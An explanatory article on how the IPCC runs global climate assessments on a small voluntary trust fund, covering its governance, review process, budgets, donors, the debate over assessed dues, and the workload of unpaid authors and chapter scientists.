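# How the IPCC produces global assessments on a small trust fund, and what that implies for AI risk assessments

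## What the IPCC does and who supplies its resources

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses the science of climate change. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) founded it in 1988, and the UN General Assembly endorsed their decision the same year. It currently has 195 member governments, and any country that belongs to the UN or the WMO may take part. In 2007 it shared the Nobel Peace Prize with former US vice-president Al Gore.

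The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its authors judge how strong the evidence is and how far the literature agrees, and use a fixed vocabulary to mark how certain each key finding is. They may discuss what different policies would lead to, but they do not tell governments which to choose (IPCC, 2024). This division of work keeps the IPCC's costs down because other institutions pay for the satellites, field stations and climate models. An assessment mostly needs people's time, plus meetings and an office.

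The IPCC's main product is the assessment report, which consists of a volume from each of three Working Groups and a Synthesis Report that draws them together. *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025) lists six so far, completed in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007, 2014 and 2023. The IPCC produces each report over an assessment cycle, which nominally lasts five to seven years. The sixth cycle (AR6) ran longer, from October 2015 to March 2023, and the seventh (AR7) began in July 2023. A cycle may also include special reports on single subjects, such as the oceans or cities, and methodology reports on how to count emissions.

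A general cash fund, the IPCC Trust Fund, supports this work and spent 6.9 million Swiss francs (CHF) in 2025. Employers and governments contribute much of what goes into an assessment directly, outside the fund. Whether anyone could fund assessments of AI risk in the same way depends on how those contributions come about, which in turn depends on who does what inside the IPCC.

### Governments, scientists and staff

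The Panel itself consists of the member governments, which meet in plenary session at least once a year. It decides the budget, work programme, report outlines and rules of procedure. Between sessions each government deals with the IPCC through a focal point, an office that nominates the country's experts and collects its comments on drafts.

The Panel elects a Bureau of scientists to serve for one cycle. The Bureau consists of the IPCC's Chair (now Jim Skea of the United Kingdom), its vice-chairs, and the scientists who lead the Working Groups and the Task Force. According to the IPCC's page about its structure, the Bureau has 34 members, and the IPCC pays none of them.

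Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change, Working Group II its impacts and how societies can adapt, and Working Group III mitigation, which means limiting climate change, chiefly by cutting emissions. Two co-chairs run each group with the help of seven or eight vice-chairs. Together they form the group's own bureau, which chooses authors. The Task Force on National Greenhouse Gas Inventories, which also has two co-chairs, develops the methods and software that countries use to calculate and report their emissions.

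Paid staff work in the secretariat and in technical support units (TSUs). The secretariat, in the WMO's building in Geneva, organises the sessions, arranges travel and manages the Trust Fund. Each Working Group and the Task Force has a TSU, whose staff help the co-chairs with the science, the logistics and the production of the reports.

### The consensus rule

The IPCC's governing principles, as amended at a session in Batumi (IPCC, 2013), require the Panel and the Working Groups to make every effort to reach consensus, both on ordinary decisions and on reports. If consensus proves impossible on a procedural matter, the WMO's General Regulations apply. If governments cannot agree on a report, their scientific differences are recorded in that report, and their differences over policy or procedure are recorded in the report of the session.

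At recent sessions, the Panel has postponed contested questions. In Lima in October 2025, it could not approve the reports of its two previous meetings. Saudi Arabia objected to wording in one report that indicated general support for a position, and France objected to that report's structure and to errors in the other. The Panel deferred both reports, according to Templeton and colleagues.

The timetable for AR7 matters much more. Governments disagree over whether all three Working Group volumes must appear in time for the second global stocktake, the review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends in 2028. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), the October 2026 session in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row without agreement on the dates. In December the Panel deferred the decision again, to a meeting in Singapore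 in March.

The Panel approves the budget one year at a time, and the Working Groups continue with whatever work it covers. The budget also requires consensus, so a government that gives nothing to the Trust Fund can hold up its spending as easily as the largest donor can.

### From outline to publication

A report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments, observer organisations (non-profit and UN bodies that the Panel has admitted) and Bureau members nominate experts, and the bureau of the relevant Working Group picks the participants. The Panel then decides whether to go ahead with the report and, if so, agrees on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. It can leave some of these decisions for later. In Hangzhou in February 2025, governments approved the outlines of the three AR7 volumes and let the search for authors begin without agreeing on publication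 dates.

Focal points, observer organisations and Bureau members then nominate candidates. Britain's focal point is in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, and the UK government published its call for applicants, *IPCC Seventh Assessment Report (AR7)* (2025), in March 2025. The bureau of each Working Group makes the final choice. According to the IPCC's guidance on nominations, each Bureau member marks their first and second preferences, and the TSU uses these to draft a list. Expertise is the main criterion, but the teams should also include a mix of scientific views, regions, men and women, and newcomers and experienced members.

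For AR7, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 people from 3,771 nominees. For AR6, it chose 743 from about 2,827, according to its factsheet on selection (IPCC, 2024) (elsewhere it gives 721; the number changes slightly as people join and resign). Nominations therefore rose by a third, even though the IPCC doesn't pay the people it appoints. The rise is weak evidence that experts are willing to do the work, because a nomination takes an expert little effort, but all 664 had accepted their invitations when the IPCC announced them. Just over half of them come from developing countries and economies in transition, compared with 44 per cent for AR6. This adds to the IPCC's costs, because the Trust Fund pays for travel by participants from those countries.

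A chapter usually has two coordinating lead authors, one from a developing and one from a developed country. They share responsibility for its content with a team of lead authors, and they may enlist contributing authors for particular passages. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who check that the team deals properly with the comments it receives. Many teams also have a chapter scientist, usually someone early in their career, who checks facts and manages the references.

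The authors draft and revise each report in rounds, partly at several lead author meetings. AR7's authors from all three Working Groups held their first meeting together in Paris in December 2025. Less than three months later, the secretariat opened its system for reviewing a preliminary "zero order" draft.

Formal review starts when the first order draft goes to experts, and anyone with relevant expertise may register as a reviewer. Under the procedures that the IPCC (2011) adopted in Kampala, this round normally lasts eight weeks, and at least six unless the Panel decides otherwise. The authors then write a second order draft and a first version of the summary for policymakers, the short text that most officials will use. Experts and governments review both at the same time, for at least eight weeks, and each government sends a single integrated set of comments. After another revision,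 governments send written comments on the summary alone.

In its factsheet on review, the IPCC (2024) counts 206,478 comments on AR6: 61,513 on first drafts, 131,076 on second drafts and 13,889 in the final government round. Authors must reply in writing to every comment on the first and second drafts. The three Working Group volumes alone drew about 250 comments for each of their 743 authors and review editors. In a secretariat progress report, the IPCC (2026) records more than 30,000 comments on the first draft of a single AR7 product, the special report on cities, which is more than any AR6 Working Group volume drew at that stage.

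Once the final draft is ready, government delegates meet as a plenary of the Working Group and go through the summary line by line until they agree on it. The scientists who drafted it take part, and their job is to see that no change departs from the chapters underneath. In a factsheet on this stage, the IPCC (2024) distinguishes three levels of endorsement:

- Approval is detailed, line-by-line agreement, and applies to summaries for policymakers.
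- Adoption is agreement section by section, and applies to the longer text of the Synthesis Report.
- Acceptance applies to the full Working Group volumes. Governments agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without discussing its lines.

The Panel must then accept the report as well. It cannot change a summary that a Working Group has approved, because every government had the chance to take part in the approval. The authors may change accepted chapters only to correct grammar, make minor edits or ensure consistency with the summary.

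Line-by-line approval is slow and is one reason the IPCC needs cash. It pays for delegates from poorer countries to travel and for interpreters in all the official UN languages at every plenary session. In return, the governments that are supposed to use the reports endorse them. An expert panel working alone could finish sooner and more cheaply, but its summary would not have that endorsement.

When the IPCC publishes a report, it also releases the earlier drafts, the review comments and the authors' replies. The AR6 volumes came out in August 2021, February 2022 and April 2022, and the Synthesis Report followed in March 2023. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, the Chair leads the Synthesis Report's writing team, and governments and experts review the draft in one combined round. For AR7, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four timetables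 that governments considered in Addis Ababa. Across the four, the dates for the three volumes ranged from April 2028 to July 2029.

### Cash, donated time and hosted units

Member governments contribute cash voluntarily to the Trust Fund. The IPCC's procedures page also lists regular contributions from the WMO and UNEP, and money from the UN climate convention, whose negotiations draw on the reports. The fund mainly pays for experts from developing countries to take part, for organising meetings, and for publishing and translating reports. It supported travel for 251 participants at the Paris authors' meeting and for 78 of the 323 people at the Lima session, a figure that includes secretariat staff and translators.

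The IPCC's authors, contributors and reviewers are volunteers. *Structure*, an older page by the IPCC, states that "None of them is paid by the IPCC." But a university, research institute or public agency usually keeps paying their salaries while they read, draft and answer comments, so their employers contribute too.

Governments supply most of the rest in kind, as staff, services or premises. The largest contribution is the TSUs. Under the practice described on that older page, the government of a Working Group's developed-country co-chair hosts the unit and supports it financially. So when the Panel elects a co-chair, it also largely decides which government will pay for that group's staff. Governments also host meetings, as Peru did in Lima, and support the participation of their own experts. The WMO houses the secretariat, and the WMO and UNEP each pay for one of the secretariat's senior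 staff.

| Cost | Who pays |
|---|---|
| Secretariat | WMO (premises and one senior post), UNEP (one senior post), Trust Fund (other costs) |
| Travel | Trust Fund for participants from developing countries and economies in transition; mostly governments or employers for everyone else |
| Author salaries | The authors' employers |
| TSU staff | Mostly the government of a co-chair |
| Meeting halls | Usually the host government, with the Trust Fund meeting other costs of the session |

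The in-kind contributions are hard to add up. Templeton and colleagues report that when the secretariat presented its 2025 list in Lima, ten governments, including France, India, Ghana and China, pointed out that it had missed some of their contributions. The list included items such as hosted units, data centres and meetings. No government or employer invoices for IPCC authors' hours, and these do not appear in the Trust Fund's accounts either.

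## What the Trust Fund pays for and how it is filled

The cash is easier to trace than the donated time. The WMO and UNEP set up the Trust Fund in 1989, and the WMO administers it in Swiss francs under the WMO's financial regulations, with an external audit. For each budget session, the secretariat publishes planned spending line by line, and it lists every donor's contributions since the fund began.

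### How the Panel adopts a budget

The IPCC (2011) revised its financial procedures in Kampala. These set the calendar year as the financial year and require the Panel to adopt a budget by consensus before the year begins. The secretariat asks the TSUs which meetings they plan, drafts the budget, and sends it to governments at least 60 days before the session. At the session, a Financial Task Team reviews income and spending and recommends changes before the Panel decides. Two government representatives chair the team, one from a developed country and one from a developing country or an economy in transition. The team has four other core members, and any government may take part.

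Each budget document now covers four years. The Panel adopts a revised budget for the current year and a proposed budget for the next. It only "notes" a forecast for the year after that and an indicative budget for the fourth year. Governments can therefore see the figures for a given year four times before it ends. For the Lima session in October 2025, the IPCC (2025) presented these budgets, in millions of Swiss francs:

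| Category | 2025 (revised) | 2026 (proposed) | 2027 (forecast) | 2028 (indicative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing bodies | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.36 | 3.17 |
| Author and expert meetings | 2.86 | 4.84 | 5.12 | 1.31 |
| Secretariat | 2.88 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 3.18 |
| Other expenditure | 2.56 | 2.02 | 1.80 | 2.15 |
| Total | 10.41 | 12.06 | 12.46 | 9.81 |

The secretariat costs about the same every year, while the cost of meetings varies with the assessment cycle. It is highest in 2026 and 2027, when authors are drafting, and falls by three quarters in 2028. The cost of governing bodies rises that year because the secretariat had provisionally scheduled three five-day sessions to approve the Working Group volumes.

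Governments adopted the 2027 budget on 4 December 2026, four weeks before the year began. According to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*, a news agency report, the budget is about CHF 10 million, compared with a non-binding forecast of 12.46 million.

Once the Panel has adopted a budget, the Secretary of the IPCC, who heads the secretariat, may commit money up to the approved amounts, provided income covers the commitments. The Secretary may also reallocate up to 20 per cent of a budget line. If the fund holds less than the approved budget, the Secretary may reduce the allocations after consulting the Executive Committee, a small group of the IPCC's senior elected scientists.

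### What the 2025 budget covers

The revised 2025 budget allocates CHF 2.11 million to governing bodies. Most of that is for the plenary sessions in Hangzhou (CHF 830,000) and Lima (CHF 760,000). The rest covers meetings of the Bureau and the Task Force's bureau, and travel to UN climate meetings.

Author and expert meetings cost CHF 2.86 million. Just over half, 1.52 million, is for the first lead author meetings of the three Working Groups. Two meetings for the special report on cities cost 468,000, and two for a methodology report on short-lived climate pollutants cost 622,440. The rest is for several smaller expert meetings.

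The secretariat costs CHF 2.88 million, of which 2.39 million pays for its established posts. The largest item under "other expenditure" is CHF 904,508 that five governments earmarked for the Working Group III TSU in Malaysia. Communications account for 488,360, and the centre that distributes the data behind the reports for 270,236. Publishing, translating and distributing reports comes to only 200,000, because 2025 fell early in the cycle. The indicative budget for 2028 includes 600,000 for the same purposes.

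The secretariat prices meetings with a handful of standard costs. It allows CHF 4,000 for each funded journey, CHF 70,000 for each day of a plenary session and CHF 30,000 for each day of a Bureau session. For an author meeting it adds 17 per cent of the travel cost as a contingency for running the meeting. The first Working Group II author meeting, with 130 funded journeys, works out like this:

- Travel: 130 × CHF 4,000 = CHF 520,000
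- Meeting costs: 17% of CHF 520,000 = CHF 88,400
- Total: CHF 608,400

A four-day plenary, such as the one in Lima, has 120 funded journeys and a daily charge:

- Travel: 120 × CHF 4,000 = CHF 480,000
- Session costs: 4 × CHF 70,000 = CHF 280,000
- Total: CHF 760,000

Under this formula, the budget for an author meeting depends entirely on how many participants come from developing countries and economies in transition. Each adds CHF 4,680 (4,000 plus 17 per cent), while participants from other countries, such as Canada, add nothing. AR7's Working Groups plan four lead author meetings each, so an author from Kenya who attends all of them adds CHF 18,720. When Working Group I lowered its estimate for its first meeting from 105 journeys to 90, its budget fell by CHF 70,200.

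The revised 2025 budget funds 943 journeys, which cost CHF 3.77 million at the standard rate, or 36 per cent of the total. The proposed 2026 budget funds 1,367 journeys, which make up 45 per cent of the total. In a paper on fundraising, the IPCC (2026) says that participation by developing countries and economies in transition takes the majority of the fund's resources. Journeys alone account for less than half of the budget in both years, though travel is the largest single cost.

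### Why approved budgets overstate spending

The IPCC spent about CHF 6.9 million in 2025, two thirds of the revised budget. One reason is that the fund pays for fewer people to travel than the budget allows. It supported 78 people in Lima, against a budget for 120 journeys, and 251 at the Paris authors' meeting, against a budget for 325. The 2026 budget provides 62 journeys for two Bureau sessions, or 31 each, but the IPCC's *Report by the Secretariat* (2026) counts only 18 funded participants at the February 2026 session.

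The IPCC also postpones or drops meetings. Governments approved a 2025 budget of CHF 10.40 million in Hangzhou. By October the secretariat had cut CHF 753,480 from the lines for author and expert meetings, more than half of it by moving events to 2026. The total still rose slightly, to CHF 10.41 million, because the same revision added the earmarked money for the Malaysian TSU.

The proposed 2026 budget has CHF 812,880 in lines that the secretariat labels as contingency, on top of the 17 per cent contingency built into the budget for each author meeting.

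The secretariat allows for underspending when it estimates how much money it will need. In its fundraising paper, the IPCC expects to spend CHF 8.8 million in 2026, "net of historically observed savings", if it works as usual. The proposed budget for that year is CHF 12.06 million. Part of the difference comes from specific assumptions, such as the fund no longer paying for the data centre, but most of it seems to be ordinary underspending.

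Approved budgets are therefore a poor measure of how short of money the IPCC is. In June 2026 an IPCC official told delegates at the Bonn climate talks that only 19 per cent of the approved 2026 budget had arrived, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. If the approved budget was the proposed CHF 12.06 million, that was about 2.3 million, or 26 per cent of what the secretariat expected to spend. Money also tends to arrive late in the year. The fund had recorded CHF 1.17 million by the end of June 2025 and 3.8 million by the end of that year. The official had good reason to worry, but the shortfall was less severe than the 19 per cent figure suggests.

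Press reports add a change of currency. In the spring of 2026, Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* gave the IPCC's annual operating budget as about $9 million from voluntary government contributions. La Nación converts CHF 10 million into $11.7 million. At that rate, the possible figures for 2025 are:

| Measure | CHF million | US$ million |
|---|---|---|
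| Contributions | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Spending | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Revised budget | 10.4 | 12.2 |

The IPCC spends about $9 million a year, which is less than its approved budget. In 2025, donors gave about half of that $9 million. Their contributions covered 55 per cent of the year's spending, and the cash balance covered the rest.

### Who contributes

The procedures set a due date of 1 January for governments' voluntary contributions, but no amount. In an annotated version, the IPCC (2011) says that money is welcome throughout the year. In a report on its finances, the IPCC (2017) reported that the largest number of contributing countries up to then was 32. This must be the number in a single year, because the list published for the Lima meeting shows that 62 countries have given at least once since 1989. The other 133 members have never given cash. In 2024, 26 countries contributed.

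From 1989 to mid-2025 the fund recorded contributions of CHF 177.2 million. The United States gave CHF 53.4 million, about 30 per cent of the total and more than the next four donors combined.

| Contributor | CHF million, 1989 to mid-2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 53.4 | 30.1% |
| European Union | 12.6 | 7.1% |
| UN climate convention | 12.5 | 7.1% |
| Germany | 12.1 | 6.8% |
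| France | 11.3 | 6.4% |
| Norway | 9.7 | 5.5% |
| United Kingdom | 7.9 | 4.4% |
| Canada | 6.2 | 3.5% |
| Japan | 6.1 | 3.4% |
| Russia | 0.30 | 0.2% |
| China | 0.29 | 0.2% |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.02 | under 0.1% |
| India, Brazil, Indonesia | none | none |

The total leaves out CHF 28.0 million that Japan sent through the fund up to 2013 for the Task Force's technical support unit. With that money included, Japan would rank second.

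Some of the world's largest economies have given very little. China contributed CHF 17,940 in 2024, enough for four and a half funded journeys. Norway, with fewer than six million people, gave CHF 527,342 that year. Russia has made one pledge, of CHF 300,000 in 2018, and Saudi Arabia has given CHF 16,500 in total, all of it before 2010. Among much smaller economies, Cambodia gave CHF 213 for 2024, and the Maldives has given a small sum in most years since 2014.

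Governments provide more than cash, so it would be unfair to rank them by this table alone. China co-hosts the Working Group I TSU, provided the meeting facilities in Hangzhou and pays the salary of a junior officer in the secretariat. India says it also contributes in kind. But hosting a unit doesn't pay for authors from other countries to travel, and the IPCC depends on a short list of donors for that. The United States provided almost 45 per cent of the fund's income in 2016 and still provided 27 per cent in 2024.

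The trust fund receives very little private money. Two foundations and the UN Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, have given less than CHF 100,000 between them since 1989, and one individual gave CHF 50 in 2018. The IPCC has considered asking for more. Some members of its task group on finances wrote *Pros and Cons of the Funding Options* (2017), which covers crowdfunding, philanthropy and business. They saw a risk of real or perceived conflicts of interest in all three and feared that such appeals would draw attention to how little governments were giving. Canada answered that a donor policy could bar outside funders from influencing the work programme. France pointed out that crowdfunding carries little risk of conflicts of interest because it collects many small sums. In 2018 the IPCC wrote to governments that the Panel had reaffirmed them as the fund's main source of money.

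### When a pledge counts as income

The IPCC's yearly contribution figures can differ from the money it received in those years, because the accounting standards it follows count a contribution as income once the agreement with the donor becomes binding. A government that promises several years of contributions can therefore appear to have given them all in one year.

France promised CHF 4.66 million in 2018 and paid it in four equal instalments from 2019 to 2022. The accounts record the whole sum in 2018 and nothing from France in the next four years. They also record in 2018 the full CHF 1.54 million that Denmark promised that year, although Denmark paid only a fifth of it straight away. Largely as a result, recorded contributions rose from CHF 4.6 million in 2017 to 13.8 million in 2018, then fell to 5.4 million in 2019. Moving just the French and Danish instalments to the years in which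 they arrived gives about CHF 7.9 million for 2018 and 7.2 million for 2019, a fall of 9 per cent instead of 61 per cent.

If a donor sets conditions on how the IPCC does the work and wants unspent money back, the IPCC records the contribution as a liability and counts it as income only once it has met the conditions. Norway paid CHF 106,534 on such terms in 2021, and in mid-2025 the IPCC had still not counted the last CHF 17,315 as income. The IPCC also left a 2015 French pledge out of its income because the money depended on France's budget legislation. The European Union's contribution for 2009 is listed as minus CHF 64,246 because the IPCC had to return money for expenses that the European Commission rejected.

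A pledge over several years helps the IPCC plan better than the same sum given one year at a time, because TSUs organise author meetings well ahead. In Lima, the IPCC's Chair asked governments for "continued and predictable multi-year funding", according to the session's draft report (IPCC, 2026). Australia had suggested in 2017 that the IPCC ask for multi-year pledges separately from larger ones, reasoning that a government that couldn't give more might still be able to commit for longer.

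### What the WMO and UNEP add

The two parent organisations support the IPCC mostly outside the fund. The WMO houses the secretariat, pays for one of its two senior posts and provides some administrative services. Both also give cash irregularly. Since 1989, the WMO has contributed CHF 5.0 million and UNEP CHF 4.1 million, each less than Switzerland has given. The WMO recorded no cash contribution from 2022 to 2024 and gave CHF 125,000 in the first half of 2025.

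Under their 1989 agreement, the WMO may not levy administrative charges on the fund's spending. Under the procedures, this means that it may bill the IPCC only for incremental costs, those beyond the support it already provides. Accounting and procurement for the IPCC, for example, are part of the WMO's ordinary overheads, which it is supposed to absorb.

That support is shrinking. The 2026 budget makes the Trust Fund pay for CHF 300,000 of administrative services that the WMO had provided in kind. The budget line for these services rises from CHF 150,000 to 450,000, though the final charge may be lower, because the secretariat's projections of March 2026 use CHF 300,000 a year. The fund also pays the WMO CHF 150,000 for computing and utilities. The CHF 300,000 moved to the fund accounts for the whole increase in the secretariat's budget between 2025 and 2026. It is more than the WMO gave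 in cash in 2025, and would pay for 75 journeys at the standard rate. The move is hard to reconcile with the principle of incremental costs, because the WMO was already providing the services.

This is a general weakness of in-kind support. The IPCC did not need to budget for these services while the WMO provided them. When the WMO stopped, the Trust Fund had to pay for them even though its income was already falling.

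### Voluntary contributions or assessed dues

Many international organisations charge their members assessed contributions, which are dues set by an agreed scale. The IPCC has had a draft clause for a similar system for decades. It provides for an indicative scale of what each member is expected to give, adapted from the scale the UN uses for its own budget. Each member would pay between 0.01 and 25 per cent of the total, and the least developed countries would pay no more than 0.01 per cent.

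The Panel postponed a decision on the scale when it first adopted financial procedures (IPCC, 1996), and again in 2011. It also deferred the competing clause, under which members would simply make annual cash contributions. The IPCC has therefore never formally settled how its members should fund it.

The idea returned in 2017, when the United States stopped contributing and the Panel set up its task group on finances. The members who compiled the table of options said that dues would let the IPCC plan ahead, that more countries would pay, and that other bodies, including the climate convention, already used the UN's scale. They also said that voluntary contributions were not tied to the work governments had approved and had been insufficient in recent years. The fund's record supported them on the shortfall, since it had built up savings from 1998 to 2012 and the IPCC had been drawing on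 them in most years since.

The United States objected to listing dues as an option. In comments that the IPCC printed alongside the table, it argued that the Panel had already rejected dues and that the IPCC's principles did not allow them. It wanted the claims about planning and fairness deleted, and proposed adding that voluntary contributions had "raised sufficient funds over 30 year history of the IPCC". Contributions had been sufficient in most of those years, largely because of American money, but the United States gave nothing in the year it made this argument.

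Canada raised a more practical objection, warning that countries short of money might disengage from the IPCC if they had to pay. This seems unlikely for the poorest countries, because the minimum share of 0.01 per cent would be CHF 690 on spending of CHF 6.9 million, less than a fifth of what the fund pays for one journey. The warning is more plausible for middle-income countries and for governments that are already lukewarm about the IPCC.

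Croatia asked whether the IPCC's legal status allowed it to charge members, and whether the WMO and UNEP could collect the money through their existing systems. In comments circulated by the IPCC (2017), China also wanted the task group to consider how the IPCC differs from organisations such as the WMO. The IPCC has no treaty of its own that could oblige members to pay, so an indicative scale is probably the most it could adopt.

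The most serious objection to dues is that some governments already contribute in kind. A government that pays for a TSU would have reason to resent a bill on top, and even the members who listed the advantages of dues accepted that the system would need flexibility. Deducting in-kind contributions from the dues is the obvious solution, but it would require the IPCC to assign them a monetary value, when it has trouble even producing a complete list of them. Governments would also have an incentive to overvalue their own contributions.

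Experience elsewhere suggests that dues help but don't remove the problem. The UN climate convention (UNFCCC) has an indicative scale of contributions, which a draft decision would renew for 2026 and 2027. But its secretariat relies increasingly on supplementary funding, which donors give on top of the core budget. The UNFCCC's *Programme budget for the biennium 2026–2027* cites a finding by the UN's auditors that this dependence makes the secretariat's operations harder to run. The World Health Organization charges its members dues and also raises voluntary money. After losing its largest donor, the United States, it proposed a base budget of $4.27 billion for 2026 and 2027, a cut of 14 per cent, according to Devex's *What you need to know about WHO's 2026-2027 budget proposal*.

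Still, a scale would probably have left the IPCC better off in 2025. If members had owed the CHF 6.9 million it spent, and all had paid in full except the United States, assigned the maximum of 25 per cent, the fund would have received about CHF 5.2 million. It actually received CHF 3.8 million, including money from the UN bodies. Some other governments would certainly have paid late or not at all, but the fund would have been worse off only if they had withheld more than a quarter of what they owed.

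Most of the extra money would have to come from large economies that now give little or nothing. The Panel can adopt a scale of contributions only by consensus, so any of these countries or the United States can block it. The task group reported twice more in 2018, and contributions are still voluntary.

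## Authors whose employers donate their time

Employers pay the salaries of the IPCC's authors, and the Trust Fund pays only for travel by those from developing countries and economies in transition. In its letter announcing the AR7 authors to governments, the IPCC (2025) warned that the fund might support only a limited number of people and asked governments that could afford it to pay for their own experts.

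### The roles

Working Group I's volume of AR6 had 234 authors and review editors, and many more people helped them.

| Role | Number | Main task | Who chooses them | Named in the chapter's citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating lead author | 31 | Runs a chapter team | Working Group bureau | Yes |
| Lead author | 167 | Drafts sections of a chapter | Working Group bureau | Yes |
| Review editor | 36 | Checks the handling of review comments | Working Group bureau | No |
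| Contributing author | 615 | Supplies text or figures on a narrow topic | The chapter's authors | No |
| Chapter scientist | 29 | Manages references, figures, data and comment files | Usually a coordinating lead author | No |

The numbers come from *IPCC Working Group I Sixth Assessment Report Authors' Survey* (Connors, Pirani and colleagues, 2023) and the IPCC's *Working Group I contribution to the Sixth Assessment Report* (2022), two debriefings by the group's own leaders and staff. Of the contributing authors, 176 were already authors for one of the three Working Groups, so they appear twice. The other 440 or so helped with a chapter without holding a formal post.

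Expert reviewers are the largest group and do the least work per person. More than 4,500 registered to review the first draft of AR7's special report on cities, according to the IPCC, and they sent an average of about seven comments each.

### Nomination and selection

The Working Group bureaus appointed 18 per cent of nominees as authors for AR7, compared with about a quarter for AR6.

Before that, a candidate has to be nominated, and countries handle this very differently. Adam Standring, a sociologist who has interviewed dozens of IPCC authors, describes the process in *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon 2023). Some governments advertise widely and simply collect CVs, and others screen the applicants first. In a few countries, he said, candidates have to be "friendly" to the government. Candidates with an unhelpful focal point can apply through an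 observer organisation instead, as one African author of AR6 did after their focal point never replied.

Applicants with two nationalities can also choose which country to apply through. Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst in Paris, first approached the French focal point, which told her the competition would be extremely tough. She became a lead author as Algeria's nominee, with French support.

The bureaus have no quotas for gender or nationality. Ko Barrett, an IPCC vice-chair during AR6, told Tandon that expertise comes first and that the Bureau then considers balance. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired Working Group I in that cycle, had about 1,000 nominations for 234 places. Publication records count, which puts scientists from Africa at a disadvantage, according to Izidine Pinto, a lead author from Mozambique. Saheb added that Bureau members had written papers with some of the people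 they chose. That is hard to avoid in a small specialism, but it favours researchers who are already well connected.

Selection was among the subjects of a review in 2010 by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies that is now part of the InterAcademy Partnership. The UN and the IPCC had requested the review after errors came to light in the 2007 assessment. On authors, its main recommendations were:

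- The IPCC should adopt formal criteria and a formal process for choosing coordinating lead authors and lead authors.
- Regional chapters should have more experts from the region, and outsiders where their contribution is essential.
- Review editors should have more authority to make sure that authors deal properly with comments.
- Authors should reply in detail only to the most important comments, briefly to other substantive ones, and not at all to editorial ones.

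The IPCC accepted much of this. Under the procedures it adopted over the next year, bureaus should aim for a balance of expertise, regions, gender and experience, and must report to the Panel on how they chose authors. Regional chapters should also include regional experts. The IPCC then adopted a new conflict-of-interest policy, and says it reviewed every AR7 appointment under it. But the procedures don't rank the selection criteria, and Standring called the selection a "black box" as late as 2023. The IPCC also kept the rule that authors must answer every comment.

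### Hours, careers and burnout

Following that rule takes a lot of time. AR6 drew roughly 250 comments per author, which would have taken a full working week to answer at ten minutes each. Authors also had to merge their answers from separate spreadsheets.

In early 2022, Connors and colleagues sent 80 questions to all 234 of Working Group I's authors and review editors, and 152 (65 per cent) answered. Many who commented on the review process called replying to comments a significant burden. Some proposed dropping written replies to editorial comments, as the InterAcademy Council had recommended 12 years earlier. Others defended the existing process because it was open and made the report more robust.

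The same study reports that between the fourth and sixth assessments, the literature on climate change grew by more than 500 per cent, review comments by 260 per cent and author teams by 140 per cent. The last figure must mean growth *to* 140 per cent of the earlier size, because Tandon counts 165 Working Group I authors in the fourth assessment and 233 in the sixth, a rise of 41 per cent. Even if the other two figures have the same flaw, as they may, the work grew much faster than the number of authors.

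Estimates of the total time are rough. The IPCC tells governments to expect "several months of work" from each lead author and coordinating lead author, plus meetings. Richard Alley, a former IPCC author, speaks of hundreds of hours in Inside Climate News' *Despite Lack of Federal Support, US Scientists Continue Work*. Kristie Ebi, a public health researcher who helped lead earlier reports, gave the highest figure. She said in Inside Climate News' *Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC* (2025) that some AR6 coordinating lead authors worked six to nine months unpaid. The work also spans years. Working Group I chose its AR6 authors in January 2018 and finished its summary in August 2021, and many authors were still checking text in 2022.

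Authors donate some of this time themselves. An IPCC task group on gender surveyed 1,520 contributors and received 533 replies (35 per cent). Tandon reports that 55 per cent of respondents named lack of time as a barrier to taking part, compared with 33 per cent for childcare and 31 per cent for inadequate financial support from their own country. The task group noted that many authors do IPCC work on top of a full-time job. If an employer keeps paying the salary but doesn't reduce the author's other duties, the author is donating evenings and weekends. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the total time comes from employers and how much from authors.

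The authors do benefit from the work. In the same survey, 93 per cent said they had learned from the experience, 81 per cent that it had raised their international reputation and 80 per cent that they had made professional connections. Ebi nevertheless insists that scientists take part because the assessments matter for policy, not to advance their careers. Both motives probably play a part, and the career benefits help explain why universities tolerate the arrangement, which works less well outside academia. Debra Roberts, a local government official from South Africa who co-chaired Working Group II in AR6, said that employers of practitioners like her often saw IPCC work as a distraction with no value.

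Some authors give up partway. Connors and colleagues describe lead authors who "disappear", leaving the rest of the team with more to do. People who had left were unlikely to answer the survey, so Connors and colleagues could only guess at their reasons, and the results probably understate the strain. The pandemic made matters worse, with meetings in the middle of the night for some and an extension of three months. For *The Reality of IPCC Authors in the 6th Assessment Cycle*, Day and Meadows (2026) interviewed AR6 authors from all three Working Groups, who described time constraints, leadership problems and poor communication. The interviewees linked these to the difficulty of synthesising a large literature in teams scattered around the world.

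Masson-Delmotte, one of the assessment's leaders, read every version of every chapter and told Tandon that her workload was not sustainable. She was glad to have done the job but determined to stop at the end of the cycle.

Chapter scientists seem to have the worst terms. The IPCC didn't pay Working Group I's 29 chapter scientists, although the TSU covered their travel where necessary. Coordinating lead authors had to find the money. In a follow-up survey, they reported using existing grants and ministry funds, and said some posts were half voluntary or had no funding. Fifteen of the 29 chapter scientists answered a separate survey, which the IPCC published. Nine of them did the job part-time alongside a full-time postdoctoral contract, and only one had a full-time contract as a chapter scientist. One described working from 10 am to 10 pm, and longer at weekends. Another said the work had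 taken a severe toll on their physical and mental health.

Nine of the 15 chapter scientists would still recommend the role and five would not. Five said they had clearly worked beyond their terms of reference, and four of those five would not recommend it. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a clear limit on the job matters a great deal. The job also helps a young researcher's CV less than it might, because the citation omits chapter scientists however much they do.

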